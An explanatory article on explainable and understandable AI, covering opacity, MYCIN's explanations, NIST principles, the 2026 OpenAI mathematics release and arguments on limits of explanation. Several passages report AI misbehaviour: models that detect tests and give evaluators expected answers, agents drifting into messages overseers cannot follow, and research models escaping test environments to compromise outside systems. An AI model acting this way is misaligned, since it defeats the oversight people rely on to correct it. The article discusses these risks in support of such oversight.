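# Explainable and understandable AI: what the terms mean, whether the methods work, and what the demand for them shows

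## What do "explainable AI" and "understandable AI" mean?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is AI that comes with an account of why it gave a particular output, or of how it works in general. The term also refers to the research field that produces such accounts. Understandable AI is a looser term for AI that its intended audience understands well enough for some stated purpose. Both terms are used today mostly because of machine learning, in which a program sets its own internal numbers by fitting them to examples. As a result, even the people who built a system may be unable to tell why it gave a particular answer. But builders of medical advice programs were already working on explanations in the early 1970s.

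When a bank refuses a woman a loan because a computer model scored her application too low, she wants to know which facts counted against her, whether any of them is wrong, and what she could change before she applies again. The bank's developer, who is responsible for thousands of decisions, needs to find out whether the model has picked up a pattern that held in the old loan records but will fail next year. A regulator wants to know whether the model treats any group of applicants unlawfully, and whether the reasons in the bank's letters are the ones that determined the scores. One document could hardly serve all three. A letter with two reasons is about right for the applicant but nearly useless to the developer, who would learn more from a chart of how the score changes with income across the whole population, though that chart wouldn't help the applicant.

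### Models and explanations of models

A model, in this sense, is a procedure that turns inputs (the facts on the application form) into an output (the score). Its parameters are the numbers inside the procedure that training sets. Suppose that the bank uses a simple points table, and lends to anyone who reaches 350:

score = 300 + 2 × (income in thousands) + 5 × (years in current job) − 40 × (missed payments)

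This model's four parameters are 300, 2, 5 and 40. The applicant earns 30,000 a year, has held her job for two years and has missed one payment, so she scores 300 + 60 + 10 − 40 = 330. Anyone who can add can see why the bank refused her. They can also see that she would have scored 370 without the missed payment, and that another 10,000 of income would have raised her score to 350. A model simple enough to read directly like this is called an interpretable model. A short list of if-then rules is another example.

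A neural network also consists of arithmetic, but it has many more steps, and they feed into one another. Each unit multiplies its inputs by parameters, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, so its output is h = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b). That output becomes an input to the units of the next layer. A small network has thousands of parameters and a large language model has billions. Income enters many of the units at once, and how far it moves the final score depends on everything else on the form, so no single parameter determines the effect of income the way the 2 does in the points table. The developer could print every multiplication that led to the refusal, but the printout, though correct, would not help anyone understand the decision.

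For a model like this, people use post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training. One simple method changes one input at a time, runs the model again and records how far the score moves. An explanation is local if it concerns one output and global if it concerns the model's behaviour over all its inputs. The applicant needs a local explanation, and the regulator mostly needs a global one. The points table provides both, which is partly why the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued for interpretable models wherever the stakes are high.

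Faithfulness is how correctly an explanation describes what the model computes. Some authors call it "correctness" or "fidelity". Suppose the bank's network lowered the applicant's score mainly because of her postcode, but the bank's letter gives the missed payment as the reason. The letter is clear and plausible, and it gives her something to do, but it is unfaithful. She could pay every bill on time for three years and the bank could refuse her again. Post-hoc explanations always carry this risk, but a correct reading of the points table does not, because the table is the model.

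### Opacity

A system is opaque to a person who does not or cannot know how it works. Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the machine thinks*, distinguished three forms of opacity, using examples that included loan qualification and credit scoring. A company or state may keep a system secret. The person affected may lack the technical training to read code or statistics. Or the opacity may come from the characteristics of machine learning algorithms and the scale at which they have to run to be useful.

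The refused applicant may face all of these together, and they call for different remedies. If the bank used the points table but kept it secret, disclosure would remove her only obstacle. If the bank published a formula in statistical notation, she would need someone to put it into plain words. If the bank used the network, neither remedy would be enough. The developer has every parameter and the training to read them, and he still cannot say why the score was 330 and not 360. A regulator with the power to demand documents and the budget to hire experts would have the same difficulty.

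The philosopher Paul Humphreys had by then given a definition that fits the developer's position. *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not, at that time, know all of its epistemically relevant elements ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Opacity therefore depends on the person and the time as well as the process. The same loan model can be opaque to the applicant but not to the developer, or opaque to the developer in March but not in June. Humphreys held that most simulations are essentially opaque, because their computations are too fast and complex for people, even working in groups, to follow in practice.

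Whether a process is opaque depends largely on which of its elements count as "relevant". *Opacity thought through* (Beisbart, 2021) points out that one can divide a computation into steps as coarsely or as finely as one likes. If we treat the loan network's whole computation as a single step from application to score, the developer knows the only element, so the process is not opaque. If we divide it into individual multiplications, nobody knows them all, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant. Beisbart also asks whether "knowing" an element means knowing that it exists, what it does, or that its result is correct.

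His own proposal is that a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. This account seems more useful for AI. It treats opacity as a matter of degree, so the points table can count as barely opaque and the network as much more so, and it counts a failure of understanding as opacity even when no fact is missing. It does not explain where the difficulty comes from. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argued that the usual accounts attribute it to the person, either to a lack of skill or to the limits of human nature, and that some cases in simulation and machine learning do not arise from such limits.

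### What MYCIN printed

The Stanford group that built MYCIN in the 1970s found that even a readable model can need explaining. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that worked from rules supplied by specialists, and it was designed to advise physicians on identifying and treating bacterial infections. Its rules were if-then statements, each with a number for the strength of the evidence. Under Rule 009, for instance, if an organism's gram stain is negative and its shape is coccus, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The team composed every rule from about 60 basic expressions in the programming language LISP, each with an English template, so the program could print any rule in words.

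*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces part of a session in which a physician answered questions from the program MYCIN. After fourteen questions, MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, and the physician typed WHY. MYCIN printed its current goal (finding the category of the organism), the conditions already established (gram-negative, rod-shaped, able to grow with or without oxygen), and the rule it was applying: if the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae. When the physician typed WHY again, MYCIN printed the next goal up, which was to identify the organism, and the rule connecting the two goals. The physician could also use HOW to ask how MYCIN had established something. When asked about the organism's use of oxygen,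 it printed the rule responsible and the strength of the evidence. When asked about the gram stain, it printed "You said so" and the number of the question the physician had answered earlier.

The program could do this because it kept a record, called the history tree, of every goal it had pursued, every rule it had tried, and whether each rule had succeeded or failed. Physicians could read the rules themselves, but the rule base held several hundred statements about patients in general. They wanted explanations mainly to learn which few rules had produced the advice for the patient in front of them, and from which facts.

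According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a retrospective by members of the project, the facility began as a debugging command, added by Edward Shortliffe, that displayed the current rule in LISP. At the weekly meetings the group saw that displaying the rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a physician. In 1973 G. Anthony Gorry of MIT, whose own group had written a program to advise on kidney failure, published an essay arguing that such programs must be able to explain the reasons for their actions in terms a physician can understand, so that the expert can correct a wrong step or fact. The Stanford group took the argument seriously, and Randall Davis turned the debugging command into WHY and HOW. The retrospective ends with five overlapping reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. These aims can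 conflict, as when an explanation persuades a physician to accept a wrong diagnosis.

*An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes* surveyed 146 physicians around 1980 and asked how important each of fifteen capabilities would be in a computer consultant, on a scale from −2 to +2. The ability to explain diagnostic and treatment decisions ranked first, with an average of 1.42. Never making an error in treatment planning scored −0.25 and never making an incorrect diagnosis −0.45, so on average the physicians did not consider an infallible program necessary. The sample leaned towards physicians interested in computing, since 85 of the 146 had signed up for a course on medical computing, and only 41% of the 149 others contacted replied. Few of the respondents had probably used the kind of program they were asked about. Still, their preference makes sense, because physicians are morally and legally responsible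 for acting on the advice, and a colleague who is sometimes wrong but explains the reasoning is easier to work with than one who is wrong less often but explains nothing.

William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN team, tried to teach medical students with the same rules by building a tutoring program, GUIDON, on top of MYCIN's explanation facility. In *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, first published in 1983, he reported his surprise at how little the facility could do for a student. One of MYCIN's rules was that a physician should not prescribe tetracycline to a patient under eight years old. MYCIN could print this rule but could not explain that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, because nobody had put that reason into the program. It also could not justify the order in which it considered possible diseases, which was often just the order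 in which the team had typed in the rules.

MYCIN was neither secret nor too large to read. Its explanations were in English, and they were faithful because they replayed the rules the program had used. But a student could read one without learning why a doctor would believe it. An experienced physician had less need of those reasons, having learned them years before. Members of the project also found that users asked simple questions that could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user already knew and what had come earlier in the conversation.

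### From DARPA to NIST

An expert system's explanation was a printout of its reasoning steps. Neural networks have no such steps in English to print, so as they displaced rule-based programs, researchers had to construct explanations separately. In 2017 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began a four-year programme called Explainable AI, which did much to establish the term and its abbreviation, XAI. DARPA wanted models that people could follow without a great loss of performance. The intended users included intelligence analysts, who have to decide whether to act on a machine's recommendation, and operators who supervise autonomous vehicles. DARPA described an explainable system as one that can give a human user its rationale, set out its strengths and weaknesses, and convey an understanding of how it will behave in future. The last requirement is demanding because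 a system meets it only if someone comes to understand how the system will behave.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards body, took the idea apart more carefully in 2021, in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*:

- **Explanation.** The system supplies evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful.** The people for whom the explanation is intended can understand it.
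- **Explanation accuracy.** The explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process (what other authors call faithfulness).
- **Knowledge limits.** The system operates only under the conditions for which its designers built it, and only when it has sufficient confidence in its output.

The principle of explanation sets no standard of quality, so a bank could satisfy it with a letter that is both false and unreadable. Separate principles of meaning and accuracy are therefore needed, but they can conflict. The most accurate account of the bank's network would run to thousands of terms, and any version short enough for the applicant has to leave most of it out. The knowledge-limits principle applies more to what the system does than to how it explains its decisions. It means the bank's model should pass an application to a person when the application looks unlike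 anything in the model's training records.

Published definitions disagree about what kind of thing explainability is. The machine-learning researchers Montavon, Samek and Müller (2018) defined an explanation as the collection of input features that contributed to a decision in a given example. By this definition, an explanation can exist whether or not anybody reads it. A 2020 technical report by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) defines explainability as a "level of understanding" of how a system came up with a given result. This makes explainability depend on the user's understanding, so a system would become less explainable if its users forgot what they had learned. DARPA's description and NIST's principles fall somewhere in between, since they concern what a system supplies but include its effect on the user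 as part of the test.

Related terms are also used inconsistently. The same ISO report defines interpretability as a level of understanding too, but of how the underlying technology works. Rudin reserves "interpretable" for models that people can read directly, and "explainable" for the practice of adding a second model to explain one that they cannot. Roscher and colleagues (2020), writing about machine learning in the sciences, call a model transparent if its designer can describe and justify the process that sets its parameters and produces its outputs. The bank's network may well be transparent by that standard, since the developer can describe and justify how he trained it, even though he cannot explain any individual refusal. Many other authors use "interpretable", "transparent" and "explainable" as synonyms. When a company calls its product explainable, then, a customer cannot tell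 from the word alone whether the model can be read, whether the product prints a list of features, or whether anyone has checked that the list is correct.

### "Understandable AI"

The demand that programs be understandable dates back at least to Gorry's 1973 essay, and the MYCIN group routinely wrote of making knowledge understandable. The label "understandable AI" is newer and usually carries a complaint. Practitioners who design and deploy AI products use it to point out that a company can give an explanation without anyone understanding it. If the bank sends the applicant a table of forty features with a decimal number beside each, it has explained its decision by the definition of Montavon and colleagues, but she may know no more than before. In this usage, "explainable AI" means that the supplier gave an explanation, while "understandable AI" means that the person who received it understood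 it.

The complaint is fair, but it gives an engineer little to work with unless it is clear who needs to understand the system and for what purpose. In *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) tried to turn the idea into a design requirement that a project states at the start. They describe understanding as a sufficiently accurate and connected grasp of a subject that supports reasoning and revision, and they hold that its adequacy depends on the recipient, the object and the purpose. A requirement should therefore name all three, along with the depth needed, the aids the person may use, the evidence that would show success and the budget. For the refused loan, one requirement might name the applicant as the recipient, the reasons for her score as the object, and deciding whether to appeal as the purpose. Another might name the developer, the model's behaviour on unusual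 incomes, and the repair of a fault, and the bank could meet either requirement while failing the other.

Whether an explanation is adequate depends on who receives it, but whether it is true does not. Zhu and colleagues observe that an explanation can satisfy its recipient and still be false. They therefore distinguish a gap in the evidence for an explanation, which calls for more investigation, from a gap in someone's understanding of it, which calls for teaching or practice. Clancey's students had a gap in their understanding. The applicant with the unfaithful letter already understands what it says, so better teaching would only entrench her error.

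Most writing on explainable AI values understanding because people who understand a system can catch its mistakes. Zhu and colleagues go further and ask what reasons for understanding would remain if an AI system could produce and check results more reliably than any human reviewer. They have in mind the collection of AI-generated mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026. They answer that people would still need understanding to decide what they want, to govern collective choices and to satisfy curiosity. In one of their design patterns, a system deploys a repair it has already verified, while an engineer reconstructs the same fault in a separate environment purely to learn. It is unknown whether any of this works. They tried the approach on two hypothetical cases, an energy technology and a public investment decision, and say these do not establish that it is effective.

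"Understandable AI" has no agreed definition. The practitioners' complaint and the engineering proposal both separate explanation from understanding, a distinction that definitions of explainable AI often blur. An explanation is something that a person or a program produces, such as a letter, a chart or a printed rule. An auditor can examine its properties, such as faithfulness, without meeting the person who received it. Understanding is a state of the person who receives the explanation, so evidence for it has to come from what that person can do. One such test is forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output for new cases. Even if a bank kept a faithful explanation of every loan it had refused, those records would not show whether any applicant knew what to change.

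## Is human understanding falling behind what AI systems can do?

Many researchers believe that AI systems are gaining abilities faster than people are learning how the systems work. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, wrote in *A Moment in Time for AI* (2024) that the capabilities of neural networks were emerging faster than our understanding of their underlying principles. In June 2026, he and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, argued this more fully in an editorial in the journal *Science*.

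### Horvitz and West's argument

According to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*, Horvitz and West want people to keep enough insight for meaningful oversight, not to understand every line of code or every parameter. They think even partial understanding helps if it reveals a risk before it becomes too entrenched to undo. They describe three trends that threaten this understanding.

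Companies now use AI systems to design and refine other AI systems in repeated cycles. These cycles can outpace human understanding, and performance may rise while the people in charge learn less about what produced each improvement. Horvitz and West call this operational opacity, meaning that people can still see the outcomes but find the mechanisms behind them harder to explain. They propose that a system contributing to its own development should also produce explanations and supporting information that humans can examine.

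AI agents, programs that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision, also exchange messages with one another. Horvitz and West think these messages could drift away from the language and patterns of reasoning that people know. The agents would still behave coherently among themselves, but an outside observer would struggle to see how they reached a decision. Horvitz and West call this interactional opacity. They want researchers to closely examine groups of agents and to encourage forms of communication that people can follow.

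The third trend concerns agents that stay with one person for a long time. Such an agent can build a detailed model of the person's preferences, fears, uncertainty and need to belong, while the person learns little about the agent. This imbalance is harder to correct because a model that recognises a test may give the answers its evaluators expect, so Horvitz and West want tests that look more like real use. It will also be harder to correct if people "gradually lose interest in understanding and guiding AI".

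### Testing the three trends

The argument about AI building AI claims that AI does a growing share of the work and that people therefore understand the product less. These claims need separate evidence. If a model writes nine-tenths of a company's code, engineers who read all of it and can predict what a change will do have lost little understanding. Engineers who only run the tests and accept whatever passes may soon be unable to say why the product works. The share of code written by AI is the same in both cases, so it measures how much work people delegate, not how well they understand the result. The editorial's conclusion depends on what the engineers can still predict and repair.

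A simpler obstacle for outsiders is that the labs don't give them access. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had reached beyond their testing environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits the labs for reporting this but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified the incidents. Burrell's term for this is opacity through secrecy, and it means that part of the public's ignorance has little to do with how fast AI is advancing.

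Horvitz and West present their claim about agents' language as a forecast. Even if agents keep using plain English, a log of their messages helps an overseer only if she can use it to predict what they will do next. Researchers could test whether people can do this by showing them the first half of a log and asking them to predict the rest.

Comparing what models know about people with what people know about models is harder, because the two have no common scale. How well an agent predicts a user's choices shows how well it models her. The user has little reason to predict the agent's internal states and may only need to know when to distrust it. TechRadar summarises the editorial as claiming that human understanding of AI is shrinking. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that understanding is growing more slowly than capability, which is easier to believe.

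### The October 2026 mathematics release

The question of pace is more concrete in mathematics, because people can count results and computers can check many of them. But mathematics is only a parallel case, because mathematicians want to understand the proofs that an AI system produces, whereas Horvitz and West are mainly concerned with understanding the system itself. Zhu and colleagues distinguish these two kinds of understanding, and a mathematician could master a proof while knowing nothing about the network that found it.

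In May 2026 OpenAI shared an unreleased model's disproof of a conjecture about distances between points. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* followed in August. In September the company announced a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow and is one of seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. On 6 October it posted 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

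OpenAI had given the model roughly 4,000 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 problems and special cases of another 27%. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. These counts partly reflect what the company chose to publish and when, but mathematicians also noticed the change in ability. Timothy Gowers, of the Collège de France and Cambridge, said that within the year AI systems had gone from the level of a mediocre doctoral student to that of a top researcher (Mediafax, *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*).

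People took much longer to understand a proof. *Setecientos problemas y una pregunta (II)* (Bañuelos, 2026) describes how Constantin Kogler, a young researcher at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and a colleague spent ten days, working as fast as they could, on understanding and rewriting a single proof that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra had found. Before they finished, OpenAI published a proof of the same conjecture. Kogler posted his own paper four hours later and considers it much better. If each of the 372 problems took two specialists ten days, one pair would need about ten years. This is only a rough indication of the workload, because many pairs can work at once and some of the proofs are short.

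The manuscripts also depend on one another. Within a day OpenAI withdrew three of them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. Another manuscript, 62 pages long, claims that no algorithm can decide which equations of a certain kind have solutions in fractions. It relies on two other results from the same release, and no one had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October. By then fourteen other proofs had needed repairs, though Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in research at this level.

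### Checking a proof and understanding it

About 42% of the main results came with a complete proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. If the code compiles without gaps or extra assumptions, the theorem as stated in Lean is proved. Someone still has to confirm that this statement is the one mathematicians care about, but that can take little work. Perhaps the most celebrated result in the release is that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues point out that the Lean statement takes nine lines and uses a standard definition of the function. A specialist could read those nine lines, trust the computer for the rest, and be confident that the result is true without understanding why.

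A successful check in Lean doesn't even show that the written proof is right. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a false proof and asked it to write the proof in Lean. The theorem was that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because it gives −1 at x = 0, where p(x) is 1. The model's code used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), so it compiled and passed the check even though the written proof was false.

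Bastounis and colleagues then compared OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes proof with its Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds the derivatives of one function up to order m by those of another up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the code needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is weaker. Elsewhere the paper and the code reach different bounds by substantially different arguments. The three mathematicians accept that the code establishes the theorem and do not claim that the written proof is wrong, but they say the paper needs the same peer review as any other.

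OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. If so, that would be reassuring about the theorem, but a mathematician who spends months trying to learn from the paper would be studying an argument that no computer has checked, because the checked proof is the one in the code.

Even expert readers could not understand some of the October manuscripts. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems. The colleague found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have put it straight in the bin. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University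 dismissed some of the texts as AI rubbish, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he looked at were better than others at citing previous work. These are reactions to a handful of manuscripts, and nobody has surveyed readers of the whole collection.

Many mathematicians are troubled by more than bad writing, because they regard understanding as the purpose of their subject. William Thurston, a winner of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, wrote that what mathematicians accomplish is "to advance human understanding of mathematics" (quoted in Boston Review). *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (Collas, 2026) calls human understanding the product of mathematical work, and theorems and proofs its residue. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, more than twenty Fields medallists signed an open letter about solutions detached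 from human understanding, and Bañuelos counts over 8,000 further supporters.

Others were delighted. Michael Douglas of Harvard said that the day of the October release began a new era for mathematics and mathematical physics. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers said a person who had proved the zeta result would instantly receive a Fields Medal. His view is compatible with the open letter, since he was judging the achievement and the medallists were worried about what people would learn from such achievements.

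Messeri and Crockett (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research*, warned of a phase in which "we produce more but understand less". The October release fits the first half of that warning better than the second. Mathematicians understood no less after the release than before it, and some quickly began to learn from the results. By 10 October, Leech and colleagues could point to follow-up work on the zeta paper, which describes its contribution as making two existing methods of comparison compatible.

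Understanding could still suffer later if people stop doing the work that produces it. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, compared a published solution to a film spoiler because people can't explore a problem as richly once they know a solution exists. Youness Lamzouri of the University of Lorraine saw amateurs use his method to get results from AI models without understanding those results. He now feels pressure to publish quickly, which leaves less time to work out why something is true. OpenAI has promised clearer papers and money for workshops on understanding major results produced by AI.

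### "White box" models and AI-written explanations

Some computer scientists reject the premise that AI systems are mysterious. Robin Hill wrote in Communications of the ACM in 2023 that we know exactly how deep learning works, and called it a "white box". A developer can inspect every parameter of a model and every activation, which is the number a unit produces for a given input. Hill thinks deep learning seems mysterious because people look for the wrong things. They search an image classifier for the unit that represents a dog's wet nose, but the network doesn't have to divide up the world as people do.

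Hill's point is a useful warning to anyone studying these systems. But Hill grants most of what Horvitz and West's argument requires, because a developer can have every number, as the bank's developer did, and still not foresee when the model will fail.

A better reason for optimism is that the tools are improving. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who look for the computations inside a network that produce its behaviour, have better methods than they had a few years ago, and AI systems can now do some of the explaining. Bastounis and colleagues, for example, suspected that one lemma did not match its Lean version and asked GPT-6 Astra to look for discrepancies. In under four minutes it identified the extra derivative, gave the page of the paper and the line numbers in the code, and explained where the difference arose. The researchers could then trace it through the code themselves.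 Checking a precise claim about named lines is much quicker than finding the mismatch unaided, which might have taken them days.

Many automated explanations don't come with anything so easy to check. The mathematician in Information Age asked another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, about one of the high-profile results, and its reply described the result as "a serious hallucination". A reader who can't follow the paper has no way to tell whether that verdict is right. A second model's opinion wouldn't help unless it pointed to a step the reader could check. The same difficulty affects Horvitz and West's proposal that AI systems should explain their own contributions to AI development. Such an explanation might be fluent but unfaithful, and if a model can give evaluators the answers they expect, it might also give them the explanations they expect.

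### Measuring the gap

Horvitz and West argue that there is a gap between what AI systems can do and how well people understand them, but nobody has measured it. Developers track capability with benchmarks, but there is no agreed measure of human understanding to compare it with.

A measure of human understanding would first have to specify who is supposed to understand what, and for what purpose, as Zhu and colleagues require of any design goal. People's own reports would not be enough. Zhu and colleagues point out that confidence, a correct answer, or the feeling that an explanation is clear cannot by itself demonstrate understanding, and that an assessment can mistake rehearsed responses for understanding. The test would need to give people new cases, as in forward simulation, or faults to find. Researchers would also need to repeat it after some months, because good performance straight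 after an explanation may not last.

Individual scores could still understate human understanding, because a group can understand something that no single member fully does. No one person understands every part of an airliner, for example. Zhu and colleagues define collective understanding as the capacity of a group whose members have complementary knowledge, can find and combine the right expertise, and can maintain it when people leave. A fair test would therefore examine teams as well as individuals.

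The measure must also distinguish the number of results people understand from the share they understand, because the number can rise while the share falls. A result counts as understood if independent specialists can explain it and apply it to a new problem without the model's help. The backlog is the number of published AI-produced results that don't yet meet that test. Suppose specialists understood 8 of the first 10 results and, some months later, 60 of the 400 published by then. They would understand far more mathematics than before, but the share would have fallen from 80% to 15% and the backlog would have grown from 2 to 340.

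Mathematicians could start such a count now, since the manuscripts are public. It would need a baseline, because papers by human authors also go unread for a while, and some are never read. A similar count for AI models would be harder to keep. A proof stays the same while people study it, but a company may replace a model before anyone has finished working out how it behaves. Researchers would then have to test whether what they had learned applied to the new model.

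## Can a system be too complex for people to understand?

Horvitz and West's argument is about pace, so slower development or better research could in principle close the gap they describe. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues for a limit that neither would remove. His unexplainability thesis is that some decisions of an advanced AI have no explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible. His incomprehensibility thesis is that, for some decisions, no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation.

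Read literally, these definitions mean nearly the same thing, but the argument for one is about the size of an explanation, and for the other, the reader's capacity to understand it. Yampolskiy is writing about a superintelligent system acting in new and unrestricted situations. He grants that people can explain and understand simple programs for narrow tasks, such as playing noughts and crosses.

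### Yampolskiy's two arguments

His main example is a mortgage lender whose neural network considers a hundred facts about each applicant. An explanation that listed all hundred facts and every parameter would be useless to the applicant, so the lender names the one or two most important facts. Yampolskiy objects that this is inaccurate, because the other 98 facts also contributed and the decision might have been different without them. In general form, his argument for unexplainability runs as follows:

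1. Every decision an AI makes follows from its input and its code. This is true of any computer program, provided that any random numbers it draws count as input.
2. A useful explanation must be simpler than the complete model but keep all the information relevant to the decision. This is Yampolskiy's stipulation.
3. Explaining a decision therefore means compressing a description of it without loss. This follows only if everything in the description is relevant.
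4. No method of lossless compression can shorten every sequence. Mathematicians have proved this. There are 2ᴺ sequences of N bits but only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter ones, so two sequences would have to share a short version, and nobody could tell which one it stood for.
5. An AI that kept to decisions it could compress would make worse decisions. Yampolskiy asserts this.
6. So some decisions of a superintelligent AI have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible.

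The proof about compression shows that some sequences can't be shortened, but not that any of them describes a decision a real AI would make. Most books make sense even though most possible strings of letters are gibberish. Yampolskiy relies on the claim about worse decisions to connect the proof to real AI, but many of the best decisions are easy to explain, such as refusing a large loan to someone with no income and ten missed payments. He needs only a few good decisions to be incompressible, which is plausible, but he doesn't prove that any are.

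The argument for incomprehensibility starts from a different idea of what an explanation is:

1. The ideal explanation of a decision is a proof that it was correct. A chess program could explain why it gave up its queen by showing that the move forces checkmate in twelve moves. This is another stipulation.
2. Proofs can be arbitrarily long and complex. This is an established fact of mathematics.
3. Human memory and attention are finite. Nobody disputes this.
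4. A superintelligent AI would make decisions whose proofs exceed these limits. Yampolskiy asserts this, by analogy with the gap between an adult and a small child.
5. So no human could completely understand the explanations of those decisions.

Yampolskiy suggests that people could not understand any concept requiring an IQ above 250, because nobody has ever scored that high. But IQ tests rank people against one another, and there is no accepted way to measure the IQ a concept requires. His comparison with children is more convincing, although adults have writing, mathematics and computers as well as more raw ability than small children.

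Yampolskiy also uses a theorem from logic to argue that some decisions have no explanation. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent formal system with a definite list of axioms, if it is strong enough for basic arithmetic, leaves some true statements about numbers unprovable. Yampolskiy matches decisions with statements and explanations with proofs, but this matching is doubtful. If a program refused a loan application, the record of its computation is a finite proof that it did so. Gödel's theorem could apply at most to the claim that refusing was the *right* decision, and lenders don't settle that by formal proof. Yampolskiy himself says that the matching need not preserve the meaning of the decision.

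### Counting explanations

Counting makes the argument from compression much stronger. Suppose a bank asks ten yes/no questions, so that there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible applications. A decision rule accepts or refuses each one, so it can be written as a table of 1,024 decisions, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible rules. Suppose also that an explanation may be at most 500 bits long, or about sixty characters of ordinary text. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2⁵⁰⁰ = 2⁵⁰¹ − 1 texts of that length or shorter. An exact explanation fits only one rule, so fewer than one rule in 2⁵²³ can have one. Yampolskiy's proof shows that some sequences can't be shortened, whereas this count shows that almost no rule has an exact explanation half as long as its table.

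People often accept an explanation that is slightly wrong, so we should allow for errors. If an explanation may give the wrong answer on a fraction p of the applications, it covers every rule that differs from it on no more than that fraction. The number of such rules is at most 2^(1024 × H(p)), where

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

At an error rate of 10%, H(p) is about 0.469, so one explanation covers at most about 2⁴⁸⁰ rules. All the explanations together cover at most about 2⁹⁸¹, which is less than one rule in eight trillion. At 20%, H(p) is about 0.722, and one explanation covers at most about 2⁷³⁹ rules. Multiplied by the number of explanations, this limit exceeds the total number of rules, so we can no longer conclude from the count that any rules are left uncovered. The limit first exceeds the total at an error rate between 11% and 12%.

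Tolerating errors helps much less when there are more questions. Thirty yes/no questions allow over a billion possible applications. A book of a million characters contains eight million bits. By the same count, almost no rule has a book-length explanation that is right on even 56% of applications, while tossing a coin would be right on about 50%.

A short description may also explain nothing. We could divide the 1,024 applications into arbitrary groups of three and record the more common decision in each group. The record would take 342 bits and be wrong on at most a third of the applications. A reader could use it to predict most of the bank's decisions, but would learn nothing about why the bank refuses people.

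### Trained models and random rules

The count covers all possible rules, and nearly all of them are random tables in which you can't predict the decision on one application from the decisions on others, so nobody could train a model to follow such a rule from examples. A model that predicts well on cases it has never seen must have learned some pattern, and a pattern can be much shorter than a table of every case. For instance, the points table in the loan example covers every possible applicant with four parameters.

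A network with a million 16-bit parameters takes 16 million bits to write down, while a table for thirty questions takes over a billion. Very few rules can be written that briefly, so any network of this size is already an exception, and counting all the rules can't show whether it also has a description short enough to read.

Some early research suggested that trained networks are larger than they need to be. In 2018 Jonathan Frankle and Michael Carbin proposed the "lottery ticket hypothesis". As Sarkar (2022) describes it in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, a large network probably contains a much smaller one that could match its performance if trained alone. When Sarkar wrote, researchers were still debating how far they could prune networks in this way. Even if the smaller network were just as accurate, it wouldn't exactly explain the larger one, because the two could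 still give different results in particular cases. It might also have far too many parameters for a person to read.

### Rao's theorems on length

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives a version of the limit that applies to individual models. He treats a model as a function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function g that approximates f and is simple enough for people to understand. He measures simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, K(f), which is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes f. Rao proves that an explanation significantly simpler than the model must be wrong for at least one input. Formally, if K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a constant, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for some input x.

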